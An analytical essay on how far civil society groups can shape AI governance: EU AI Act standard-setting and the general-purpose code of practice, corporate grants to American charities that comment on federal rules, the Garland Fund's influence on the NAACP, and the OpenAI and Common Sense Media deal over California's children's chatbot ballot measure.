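Tenant farmers in the Tennessee Valley had few ways to be represented when the TVA made its farm policy. The European Union (EU) has tried to address a similar problem by law. A 2012 regulation lets organizations representing workers, consumers, the environment and small firms take part in writing Europe's technical standards, and the EU pays much of the cost.

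The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, made standards important to AI policy. Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Their makers have to manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system, but the Act does not set a limit on bias. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. A company that follows the finished standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it has obeyed the law. For most high-risk systems, the company also checks its own compliance.

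Outside groups also took part in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the Act created an advisory forum.

| | Who takes part | What outside groups can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee (JTC 21) | Experts from national standards bodies, four EU-funded organizations, approved liaison groups | Propose and argue over text | National standards bodies vote, then the Commission accepts or refuses the standard |
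| Code of practice | Nearly 1,000 organizations and individuals | Comment on drafts | Independent chairs wrote it, the Commission and national governments approved it, and each company chose whether to sign |
| Advisory forum | Members appointed by the Commission, plus five permanent members | Give opinions and recommendations | The Commission and national governments |

### A seat without a vote

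National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to the working groups of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Anyone in a working group can argue for a change, and the group tries to reach consensus. Liaison groups, including the children's rights organization 5Rights, can attend and speak, but only the national bodies vote on the finished draft. Liaison status "simply allows you to participate," according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?*.

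The four EU-funded organizations have no vote either. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ANEC represents consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents environmental interests, and Small Business Standards represents small firms. The first three need mandates from national organizations in at least two-thirds of EU countries. The ETUC therefore represents a German warehouse worker through her union and its national confederation, but she doesn't vote on who goes to the meetings.

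These organizations do hold some useful posts. The ETUC and Small Business Standards proposed a task group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reported that the ETUC has chaired the group from the start and that Cezara Popovici of ANEC joined as co-chair in 2025. Small Business Standards runs the working group for risk management and quality management standards. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes.

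People outside the committee get one chance to comment on a draft, during the public enquiry. Anyone from a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can respond, according to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

The advisory forum covers a broader subject but has less influence over any particular text. The Commission has to consult it before requesting standards, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members. CEN, CENELEC and a third standards organization have permanent seats, as do the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. Unions and consumer groups have no permanent seats and depend on the Commission to appoint them.

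### Who sits on the standards committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one, mainly from LinkedIn. It identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 percent, came from civil society. Microsoft had four current employees on the committee.

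A later count seems to contradict this one. In March 2025 the inclusiveness task group sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. In February 2026 the European Commission told an official inquiry that the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered.

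Both counts could be right, because only 38 percent of the people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample worked directly for corporations. If the consultants described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would be 62 percent. Insiders told the group that big technology companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to name their clients, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The sample was also incomplete, since JTC 21 has more than 300 experts according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

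Who sits on the national committees may matter more, because those committees decide how their countries vote. Civil society accounted for about 4 percent of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, then realizing that "they all have the same line manager."

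The Commission answers that writing these standards takes technical knowledge, and that companies are the ones who will use them. That is a good reason to include their engineers, but a weaker one for letting industry settle how much discrimination a hiring system may produce, which is a question of values. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of standards bodies in the Act, describes a dilemma in which standards organizations arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, but the groups with a stake in the answers may never agree.

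### What it takes to participate

Natalia Giorgi, who worked on standards for the ETUC, said that combining everyone's feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job in itself. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Someone from another nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months, and that some other participants had been doing this work for twenty years.

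Much of the work also happens at two global organizations, ISO and IEC, whose standards CEN and CENELEC often adopt. Companies are even more dominant there, and the EU-funded groups have no automatic right to attend. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, said that joining the global committees as well would require twice the resources.

The outsiders have sometimes won. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing global standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. The standard covers risks to the organization using it, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both the European and global committees said the standard's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit. JTC 21's experts argued over the standard for more than a year, and the Commission ruled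 it unsuitable.

The Commission's power to refuse a standard probably did more to produce this result than anything a group without a vote could do. But such groups can point out a problem that the Commission then acts on. The dispute also took up time, and some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted this.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but work on them fell behind. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to allow publication without the usual final vote. Leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* reported that the two organizations called the change "exceptional."

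These shortcuts hurt groups without a vote more than others. A working group that needs consensus has to deal with the ETUC's objections, but a small drafting group with a deadline can more easily pass over them. The committee's new calendar also set strict time limits on resolving comments, which is hard on an organization with one person reading everything.

After the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026, the main deadline for high-risk systems moved by 16 months to December 2, 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other deadlines moved to August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the package only postponed the problem.

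The delay means fewer protections for someone rejected by hiring software in early 2027. It also gives the ETUC more time to influence the standard on bias, which was still a working draft in the spring of 2026. During a five-week consultation, the ETUC submitted proposals for reducing bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. By then another standard had gone to the national bodies for a formal vote.

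### The fight over secrecy

Participants in JTC 21 are not allowed to reveal who else attended a meeting or whom they work for. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions but cannot give them orders. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to require consultants to name their clients. It suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

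The European Commission replied that those rules forbid conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude every company that makes AI systems. This explains why it rejected a ban on conflicts, but not why it could not support disclosing them. Its only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. It also said that releasing the committee's working papers would harm the two organizations' commercial interests.

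The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the public must also have access to minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission was monitoring the process and would review each standard before approving it, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She did encourage the Commission to push the standards organizations to be more open, which was part of what the campaigners wanted. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions.

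### The code of practice

Signing the code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that signs can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants could comment on each draft, but only the companies that make the models were invited to workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that other participants could do little in meetings except vote for questions in an online tool.

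The Commission's justification was that the companies would have to carry out the code, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops. Drafters do need to know whether a rule is workable. But the companies could also refuse to sign, an advantage that sharing minutes could not offset, and the chairs had more reason to worry about losing Google than about losing a charity.

Rights groups had asked above all that every signatory assess its models' risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. The final text of July 10 requires companies to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells them to consider fundamental rights when they look for other serious risks. This is better than the third draft, but each company still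 decides whether any risk to rights needs a full assessment.

Groups concerned with safety got more of what they wanted. The final code generally requires outside evaluators to test the most capable models, but a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The Future Society, a nonprofit that took part, complained that regulators would receive a company's risk report only once the model was on the market.

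Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In February 2026, Anjinho opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines, including on energy reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). In October she closed an inquiry into the energy use of general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims for energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

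### Captured, or just weak?

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give people. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. She also classed "placation" as tokenism, using the term for arrangements that let people advise while officials keep the right to judge the advice. Work on the code was mostly consultation, and the advisory forum closely fits placation. JTC 21 is harder to classify because its working groups try to resolve objections even from people who cannot vote.

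In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply Arnstein's criticism to AI companies that consult the public. Whoever runs a consultation chooses the questions and can leave out any that threaten their plans. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews suggesting that commercial labs ask for quick input on narrow matters and seldom let the public help decide what to build. They argue that people also need ways to challenge decisions from outside, which requires the capacity to organize, a separation of powers and independent information.

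By those criteria, the EU process has strengths. It pays some of the challengers, and Parliament or a national government can formally object to a standard after the Commission has approved it. But it does badly on information, because a group that wants to challenge a draft can't easily show which companies wrote it.

The ETUC cannot outvote anyone, but it does not look captured. Giorgi publicly objected to letting private organizations make decisions about fundamental rights, a policy that both the Commission and the companies favored. There is no sign that the ETUC would change its position if they changed theirs.

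A weak group can still be useful to the organizations it disagrees with. When the Ombudsman asked CEN and CENELEC how open their work was, they cited "significant efforts" to inform the public, including the inclusiveness newsletter, which the ETUC coordinates and which had about 500 subscribers. The Commission likewise mentioned the ETUC's leadership of the task group. The arrangement resembles what Selznick called formal co-optation, whether or not anyone intended it.

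I think the ETUC is still right to keep helping to draft the standards. They will have legal effect whether or not civil society groups attend, and participants from those groups told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protections in the drafts. But outsiders can't check that claim while the minutes are secret. If the ETUC published what it asked for and what it got, as far as the rules allow, it would be harder for others to use its presence as evidence that workers had been heard.

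### Access Now walks out

The digital rights group Access Now made the opposite choice as a member of the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to develop good practices. By 2020 the partnership had about a hundred members, more than half of them nonprofits.

Access Now resigned from the partnership that October, after a little over a year. It said civil society's role there was shrinking, and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition and similar technology that enables mass surveillance. The partnership was unlikely to support a ban because it depended on agreement with companies that sold such technology.

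The partnership continued, and there is little sign that the resignation changed what its corporate members did, though they could no longer cite Access Now's membership as a sign of approval. Access Now gave up little by leaving, because the partnership could only make recommendations and Access Now could campaign for a ban just as well from outside.

The ETUC would give up more by leaving JTC 21, since it is the only body there whose job is to speak for workers. Threatening to leave might be more useful than leaving, because CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have helped groups like the ETUC take part, and a public walkout would be awkward to explain.

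Reporters Without Borders quit the drafting of the code in the spring of 2025, complaining that the drafts ignored the public's right to reliable information, and the drafting continued without it.

### Paying for representation with public money

Few of these groups could attend without public money. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000, the ETUC €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million, according to the European Commission. The total of about €4.2 million covers their work on all standards, including those unrelated to AI. The ETUC, which represents workers, receives less than a tenth of it. The Commission's evaluation found that the grants offset most of the groups' costs.

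These grants spare the groups from relying on the companies whose products they judge, but make them depend on the Commission for money. The 2012 regulation requires ANEC to be independent of business, but it can't make ANEC independent of the Commission, because ANEC gets nearly all its income from the EU and a few neighboring countries. The ETUC is less dependent on the Commission because national union confederations pay it dues.

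ANEC has nevertheless criticized the system it is paid to take part in. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), ANEC and BEUC, both consumer groups, complained that civil society did not have enough of a say, and that the AI Act had blurred the line between what belongs in law and what lawmakers can leave to standards bodies. The first complaint carried little risk because the Commission also says it wants more participation, but the second was bolder because the Commission had chosen to rely on standards.

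Still, the formal complaint against the Commission came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which takes no money from EU institutions or companies. The funded groups may have thought they could achieve more from inside, or been reluctant to accuse their funder of breaking the rules, but outsiders cannot tell which. Public grants can also come with new conditions. In late 2024 the Commission told environmental groups that they could not use money from a major EU program to lobby on specific policies, and conservative members of the European Parliament attacked such funding in 2025.

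The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) proposed funding more kinds of organizations, setting up a central office to support them, and giving grants to more individual experts from civil society so they could take part. More recipients would make it harder to silence everyone by cutting one grant, although the money would still come from the same source. The individual grants could also pay for places in national delegations, which may be the best use of the money because the national standards bodies have the votes.

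## American charities that took corporate grants and commented on federal rules

EU law requires the consumer group ANEC to be independent of business. American charities that comment on federal regulations face no such requirement, and many take grants from companies with a stake in the same regulations.

Before making a rule, a federal agency generally has to publish a draft and give the public 30 to 60 days to comment. It must consider the comments and explain its final decision, and a court can throw out the rule if the agency skips these steps. Officials expect a bank to oppose a rule that would cost it money, so they may give more weight to comments from a charity that seems to have nothing to gain. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether charities that commented on rules had recently received money from companies that commented on the same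 rules.

### Matching grants to comments

The researchers began with 1,397 of the largest American companies, 532 of which had charitable foundations. Foundations must list every grant over $5,000 in their public tax returns. The researchers matched these grants to comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 on regulations.gov, the government's website for commenting on federal rules. At least one comment came from 892 of the companies and 11,002 of the charities that the foundations supported. The study leaves out gifts that companies made directly because those gifts can't be traced.

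Companies naturally fund charities with similar interests. A drug company, for example, will give to medical charities, and both will comment on health rules, so this overlap alone would prove little. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair of company and charity across years, to see whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule when the charity had received a grant from the company that year or the year before.

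A company and a charity were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had recently given the charity a grant. The figure was 46 percent in a stricter test that allowed for years when either was unusually active. Both increases are from a very low base, because most possible pairs have nothing in common. About 18 pairs in every 10,000 commented on the same rule in a given year, and a recent grant added about 13.

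Grants from the year before a comment strongly predicted joint commenting. Grants from the same year, some of which must have come after the comment, predicted it only weakly, and in the strictest test, grants from the following year did not predict it at all. If companies and charities were simply growing closer over time, later grants should have predicted it too. The result also gives no sign that companies waited to see a comment before paying for it.

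The government classes some federal rules as "significant," often because they affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. For every five comments that companies submitted on these rules, agencies received three from charities those companies funded. About half of the charities' comments involved a recent grant.

Most corporate giving is probably unrelated to regulation. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of it may be politically motivated. That was still two and a half times the annual giving of companies' political action committees, which fund election campaigns.

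### Whether charities echo their donors

To compare what companies and charities wrote, the researchers listed the words in each comment, giving more weight to words that few other comments used. They then used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together, so that two comments could count as similar without using the same words. This method represented each comment as a vector, and the smaller the angle between two vectors, the more similar the comments.

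After a recent grant, a charity's comment was more similar to its donor's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation. This is a small change, enough to move a typical pair from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile if the similarity scores follow a bell curve. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Because this is an average, a few charities could have changed a great deal while many did not change.

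Two comments can use the same words and still disagree, so Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was. Grants made no detectable difference to how closely a charity's score matched its donor's. The researchers take this as evidence that charities were not using their donors' words to argue against them, but the test also gives no sign that charities moved toward their donors' opinions.

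### What the agencies did

When an agency publishes a final rule, it also publishes a discussion of the comments it received. The researchers compared companies' comments with these discussions rather than with the rules, which are too terse and technical for the method to work. They therefore did not measure whether the rules themselves moved toward the donors' positions.

When a charity that a company had recently funded commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's discussion of the rule was closer to the company's comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies also cited such companies 33 percent more often than others commenting on that rule. The citation result covers only agencies that regularly name commenters. When all agencies are included, the difference is much smaller and sometimes not statistically significant.

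These results show that companies got more attention from agencies when a charity they funded also commented, but an agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it. The grants may not explain the extra attention, because a company that cares a lot about a rule may fund charities, write a better comment and lobby harder. The results did not change after accounting for what companies spent on lobbying each agency, but the lobbying records do not show which rule a company was lobbying about, and they leave out its other contacts with officials.

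### Buying a comment or paying for a voice

Grants could change what charities say, or companies could seek out charities that already agree with them and give them the means to speak. The 2018 working-paper version of *Hall of Mirrors* concluded that the patterns suggested companies used grants to "induce" favorable comments. The published article gives both explanations.

Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. The next year, the bank and Greenlining both commented on a proposed rule that would make lenders keep 5 percent of the risk on mortgages unless the loans were especially safe. Both wanted a looser definition of a safe loan and warned that requiring large down payments would shut out borrowers. The grant may have influenced Greenlining, but a group with its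 purpose had good reason to take this position anyway. The researchers do not accuse anyone of deception.

Comparing the same company and charity at different times rules out one innocent explanation, that some companies and charities always think alike. The researchers also compared comments to the same agency by similar kinds of companies and charities, and still found slightly more similarity after a grant. They can't rule out that a company gives money just when an issue comes up on which the charity happens to agree with it. As they point out, this would take very precise targeting, but it is plausible because large companies employ people in Washington to follow upcoming rules.

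The pattern was stronger for rules that drew many comments and in industries that a few companies dominate. Both explanations would predict this, since a company with more at stake has more reason both to buy a comment and to help an ally write one. The similarity of the comments is the weakest of the main results, though it is the most direct statistical evidence that grants change what charities say.

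Case studies provide stronger evidence that this sometimes happens. The American Association of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation, it called the scientific evidence "unclear." In 2014 the Florida branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) sent state regulators comments that copied the lobbying materials of Florida Power and Light, an electric company that had just doubled its donations. Their director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the company. These cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and journalists looking for scandals, so they can't show how common the practice is.

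### How an honest comment can mislead

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a proposed lending rule would hurt poor borrowers. A bank says the rule would hurt them, but it would say so whether or not that were true. Ten charities study the rule. Each has an 80 percent chance of reaching the right answer, their mistakes are unrelated, and none can afford to write a comment. The bank finds one that thinks the rule is harmful and gives it a grant, and the charity writes a comment saying exactly what it believes.

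A regulator who doesn't know about the grant will assume that this charity would have commented whatever it concluded. The charity has an 80 percent chance of calling the rule harmful if the rule is harmful and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, so the regulator's estimate of the probability that the rule is harmful rises from 50 to 80 percent.

But the bank had ten charities to choose from. If the rule is harmless, the chance that at least one of them has wrongly concluded it is harmful is still 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the rule is harmful, the bank is almost certain to find a charity that says so. The comment was therefore nearly as likely whether the rule is harmful or harmless, and the regulator's estimate that it is harmful should rise only from 50 to about 53 percent. If the charity would have written anything the bank wanted, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

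In this example, it makes little difference to the regulator whether the bank bought the charity's opinion or found a charity that already held it. It matters more to the charity's constituents, because a charity that changes its position for a grant has been captured, while one that takes money to say what it already thought may be serving them well. If the other charities had money of their own, the regulator would also hear from those that thought the rule harmless.

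### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Donors who share a group's broad aims can also change what it works on. In 1920 Charles Garland, a young heir who objected to private wealth, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, who had founded the American Civil Liberties Union that year, persuaded him to put the money into a fund for radical causes. The fund opened in 1922 as the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP, was the fund's only Black board member.

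The NAACP was then campaigning mainly against lynching and mob violence. It had persuaded the House of Representatives to pass an anti-lynching bill, which died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. The Fund's first two grants to the NAACP, worth about $3,400, paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill.

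The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Fund later redirected the NAACP toward education. Garland had told the directors not to use conditions or promises to control the groups they supported, and at first the directors only responded to applications. In May 1929, as the money ran low, they stopped accepting applications and began designing projects themselves.

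In 1924 Johnson advised the Fund to make the campaign against lynching its first priority. Fairer funding for Black schools came last among his five recommendations. In 1929 a committee that included him proposed a civil rights campaign costing about $300,000. The smallest item was $10,000 for work on lynching. By May 1930 this had become a $100,000 plan for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, with no money for fighting racial violence. The board approved it 6 to 5. Three representatives of the Fund and two of the NAACP were to oversee the money.

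Francis bases her case largely on letters from that spring. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long to send cost estimates. White answered that he and his colleagues were unsure what Ernst was looking for, and that if Ernst told them, "I will give you what you want." When White sent the draft, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship."

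The Depression then shrank the Fund. In 1934 the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, had only $10,000 and decided to spend it all on education. Twenty years later the education campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. Francis calls what happened "movement capture." She read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and found that the board discussed racial violence more than schools, voting or labor in every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply.

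The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, points out that the Fund paid out barely $30,000 for the lawsuits, about 3 percent of what it spent in its lifetime. The lawyers carried on for two decades, which is hard to explain if they were only following a donor. But in 1930 the NAACP's leaders expected $100,000, the largest gift anyone had ever offered them, so the prospect of that money could have determined where the campaign started, even if it doesn't explain why the campaign lasted.

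*Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Dan Ernst, 2020) reports that Witt also contends the influence ran the other way, with NAACP leaders steering the Fund's money toward what they already wanted. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025), Witt describes the lawsuits as part of a plan to help Black workers organize by educating them and protecting them from violence. He argues that, in a country almost 90 percent white, Black leaders deliberately looked for causes that white allies would also support. According to a review on the law blog Balkinization (2025), Nathan Margold, the lawyer who planned the campaign with the Fund's money, hoped to make states bear the true cost of separate schools and so recover Black people's own taxes.

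Francis accepts that the NAACP's leaders acted strategically, but says this account leaves out how few choices they had when white donors controlled the money. The letters support her on the plan of 1930, because White sounds in them as if he is filling in someone else's outline. The minutes are weaker evidence, because a board with a large schools project will discuss schools more, no matter who chose the project.

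"Capture" still seems too strong for what happened, which is that a sympathetic donor changed which of the constituents' interests came first. The Fund's directors gained nothing from the change except a project they preferred, and Black families had an obvious interest in better schools. The NAACP also kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law. But nothing in Francis's account suggests that anyone consulted the members about the change, though they had paid for most of the NAACP's earlier work.

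### Disclosure

The government could require charities to name their funders whenever they comment on a rule or testify. The tax returns are already public, but an official reading hundreds of comments is unlikely to search them. In a model by Bertrand and colleagues, disclosure can reduce the harm in some circumstances. They did not test this result on real comments, and their data do not separate charities that mentioned a grant from those that did not.

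The best evidence on disclosure comes from cases where someone other than the charity revealed the funding. When AT&T wanted to buy its rival T-Mobile, the charities that wrote to regulators in support included a homeless shelter in Louisiana and the Gay & Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation (GLAAD). None of them disclosed that AT&T's foundation had funded them. After the press reported GLAAD's endorsement and the funding, its president and six board members resigned. Disclosure can therefore help a group's supporters hold its leaders to account, as well as inform the regulator. But these cases were scandals, and a routine funding disclosure at the bottom of every comment might attract much less notice.

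Naming the funder may not be enough, either. In 2019 several groups that had received grants submitted written testimony supporting a bailout of FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt power company in Ohio. The Energy and Policy Institute examined the testimony files and found that a company lobbyist had created all of them. A rule that also required charities to say who drafted their testimony would have covered this case. Chicago Booth noted that the institute is itself funded by charities that support conservation and action on climate change.

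Even perfect disclosure would solve only part of the problem in the lending example. The regulator could give the funded charity's comment less weight, but would still hear nothing from charities that disagreed and could not afford to comment. The regulator might also discount a charity that had reached the right answer on its own.

### Dues, many donors and caps

Before the Garland Fund, the NAACP had received no foundation grants and had no donors of $1,000 or more. It relied mainly on its members, and was free to pursue a cause that wealthy donors thought too radical. But it was always short of money, which made the Fund's offer hard to refuse. The Florida branches also had members, but still took $225,000 from the electric company. These cases suggest that dues protect a group's independence only while they cover the work it wants to do. Bertrand and colleagues did not compare charities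 that live on dues or small gifts with those that depend on large grants, so they provide no statistical evidence on this point.

There is also no evidence on capping how much a charity may take from one funder. The study's main tests record whether a charity received a grant from a company, not how much of its budget the grant supplied.

A leaked document from the oil company Mobil's foundation gives a reason to doubt that a simple cap on each donor's grants would work. It lists planned grants for 1994, most with a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil." One was $15,000 for the American Council on Science and Health, whose director Mobil valued as a counterweight to "so-called 'public interest' groups." Seven other companies, mostly in oil and chemicals, had each given the council between $10,000 and $25,000. No single donor dominated, but many wanted similar things from regulators. A limit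 on money from any one industry would deal with this better, though these studies tested neither limit.

Some groups refuse certain donors. Under guidelines for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments should regulate the industry's charitable activities as far as they can. The guidelines followed research showing that cigarette companies had used gifts to win allies. A charity can also accept corporate grants and still say what it thinks, at the risk of losing the money. After the NAACP's St. Louis branch criticized coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, Peabody Coal, a regular donor, stopped giving. "We only give money to our friends," the company explained. The NAACP's national office included the story in a 2019 warning to its local branches about energy companies' money.

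## OpenAI, Common Sense Media and the California campaign on children's AI safety

In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, sponsored a California chatbot bill that OpenAI, one of its business partners, lobbied against. The group had 21 such partners, including cable and streaming companies that license its ratings. Together they had contributed about $10 million the year before, just under a third of its revenue, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids in the Age of AI* (2025). The group was producing training for teachers with OpenAI and would not disclose their financial arrangement. Its founder, Jim Steyer, said he told partners that "we're also going to criticize you."

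Sponsoring the bill was good evidence that he meant it. In January 2026, three months after the governor vetoed the bill, Common Sense and OpenAI announced they would campaign together for a ballot measure on the same subject.

### From rival measures to a joint one

The bill, AB 1064, dealt with companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a friendship over many conversations. General models such as ChatGPT can count as companions too. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Lobbyists for OpenAI and industry groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

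Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the children's AI safety bill in October 2025. In his veto message, he called such conversations "abhorrent" but said the state should not "effectively ban" the technology for children, and he promised to work on another bill the next year. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, Steyer blamed the veto on "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby."

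Californians who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, bypassing the governor and the legislature. A week after the veto, Common Sense filed a measure that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The measure would have required the state to assess the risks of AI products and identify those "unacceptable" for children, ArcaMax reported.

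OpenAI responded with its own measure, which largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). A 2025 law by state senator Steve Padilla already required chatbot companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. It also let people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. OpenAI's measure could still have canceled Common Sense's even if voters approved both, because each contained a clause under which the measure with more "yes" votes would win.

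On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

Common Sense dropped its plan to keep whole categories of AI products away from children and settled for rules on how chatbots treat them. OpenAI gave up a measure that would have placed few demands on it and accepted independent audits, yearly risk assessments and parental controls. It also accepted age checks and a ban on targeted advertising, the two terms that Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) lists first.

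In return, OpenAI got a partner that voters trusted. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate."

### For and against the deal

Common Sense Media (2026) called the act the strongest measure of its kind in the country. Steyer said the two organizations would work together "rather than confuse voters with competing measures." He wanted to avoid repeating the mistake made with social media, when companies "used our kids as guinea pigs," and promised to "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot."

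This argument was reasonable, because the governor had just vetoed the stricter bill, and a campaign against OpenAI would have been expensive and might have failed. Steyer also cited polls in which overwhelming numbers of voters in every party wanted stronger protections for children. But those polls show support for regulation in general, not for this compromise.

Other child-safety groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense learned that it had made a deal without them. John Bennett, director of one of those groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), said this was the first thing that alarmed him, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He was also puzzled that Common Sense had compromised before the bargaining started, because advocates, he said, usually propose something very strong and bargain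 down from it in the legislature.

CITED and Tech Oversight California argued in a letter to lawmakers that the measure, which protected children against "severe harms," left out much of the mental and emotional distress that chatbots can cause. They also said it would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer laws. Common Sense did not directly address these points when KQED asked about them.

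In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition objected that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. The coalition's letter argued that a company with this record should not write the rules.

Critics also worried that the measure would be hard to change. Padilla opposed putting it in the state constitution, and Bennett pointed out that later amendments would need two-thirds of the legislature. But some who preferred to leave the issue to the legislature did not want stricter rules. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) complained that the ballot proposals would have limited lawmakers' role, and in the same letter it opposed the replacement bill unless lawmakers amended it.

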